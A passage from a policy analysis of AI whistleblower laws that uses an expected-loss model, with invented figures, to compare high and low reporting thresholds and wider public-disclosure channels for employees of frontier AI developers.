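In the expected-loss model's example, making a report more likely to work strengthens the case for reporting more than lowering the threshold does. Let r be the chance that a report changes the company's decision, and V the amount the employee would give up to be sure of changing it. She should report if rV is greater than her expected loss. With r at 0.1, V has to exceed $17 million under the high threshold and $11 million under the low one. If r rises to 0.5, the high-threshold figure falls to $3.4 million.

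The people who can change a decision within a week are usually inside the company. SB 53 protects a covered employee who goes to a manager, but when OpenAI staff warned executives about unmonitored tests, the executives kept to their schedule. Directors may be more willing to intervene, but they might not see a report made through the anonymous channel until the end of the quarter. SB 53 does less to provide a recipient who can act in time than to meet the argument's other four requirements.

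### Three possible designs

A legislature could keep a high threshold for every protected report of danger, as California did, or use a low threshold, as New York did. It could also combine a low threshold for reports to the company and authorities with a right to go public about graver dangers, roughly as European and British law do. The table applies the same invented numbers to an employee with early evidence and assumes she has a 30% chance of meeting the bar for going public.

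| Design | Expected loss if she tells an authority | Expected loss if she tells the press |
|---|---|---|
| High threshold | $1.7 million | $2 million |
| Low threshold | $1.1 million | $2 million |
| Low threshold, with wider channels for graver dangers | $1.1 million | $1.7 million |

The high threshold is the worst option for employees. Its advantage is that it reduces the number of reports, which helps most if officials would otherwise get more than they can sort. With only a handful of frontier developers, officials seem unlikely to have that problem at first.

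The low threshold removes most of the reason to wait for better evidence, and it makes it safer to report small lapses separately. Its main drawback is that employees could turn ordinary disagreements about safety into legal claims. Bommasani and colleagues also note that covering contractors and outside parties may require developers to build more reporting channels, but that burden comes from who is eligible, not from how grave the danger must be.

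Wider reporting channels most help an employee who is worried about a release next week. Few people may use them, because a manager who knows that an employee can lawfully call a newspaper has a stronger reason to listen while the matter is still private. This makes a report more likely to work, which changing the threshold for telling the attorney general cannot do by itself. The drawbacks are some false alarms, some leaks of dangerous detail, and probably a harder fight in the legislature. A state unwilling to accept them could get part of the benefit by requiring the attorney general to answer urgent reports within days and letting the office seek a short delay while it checks them.
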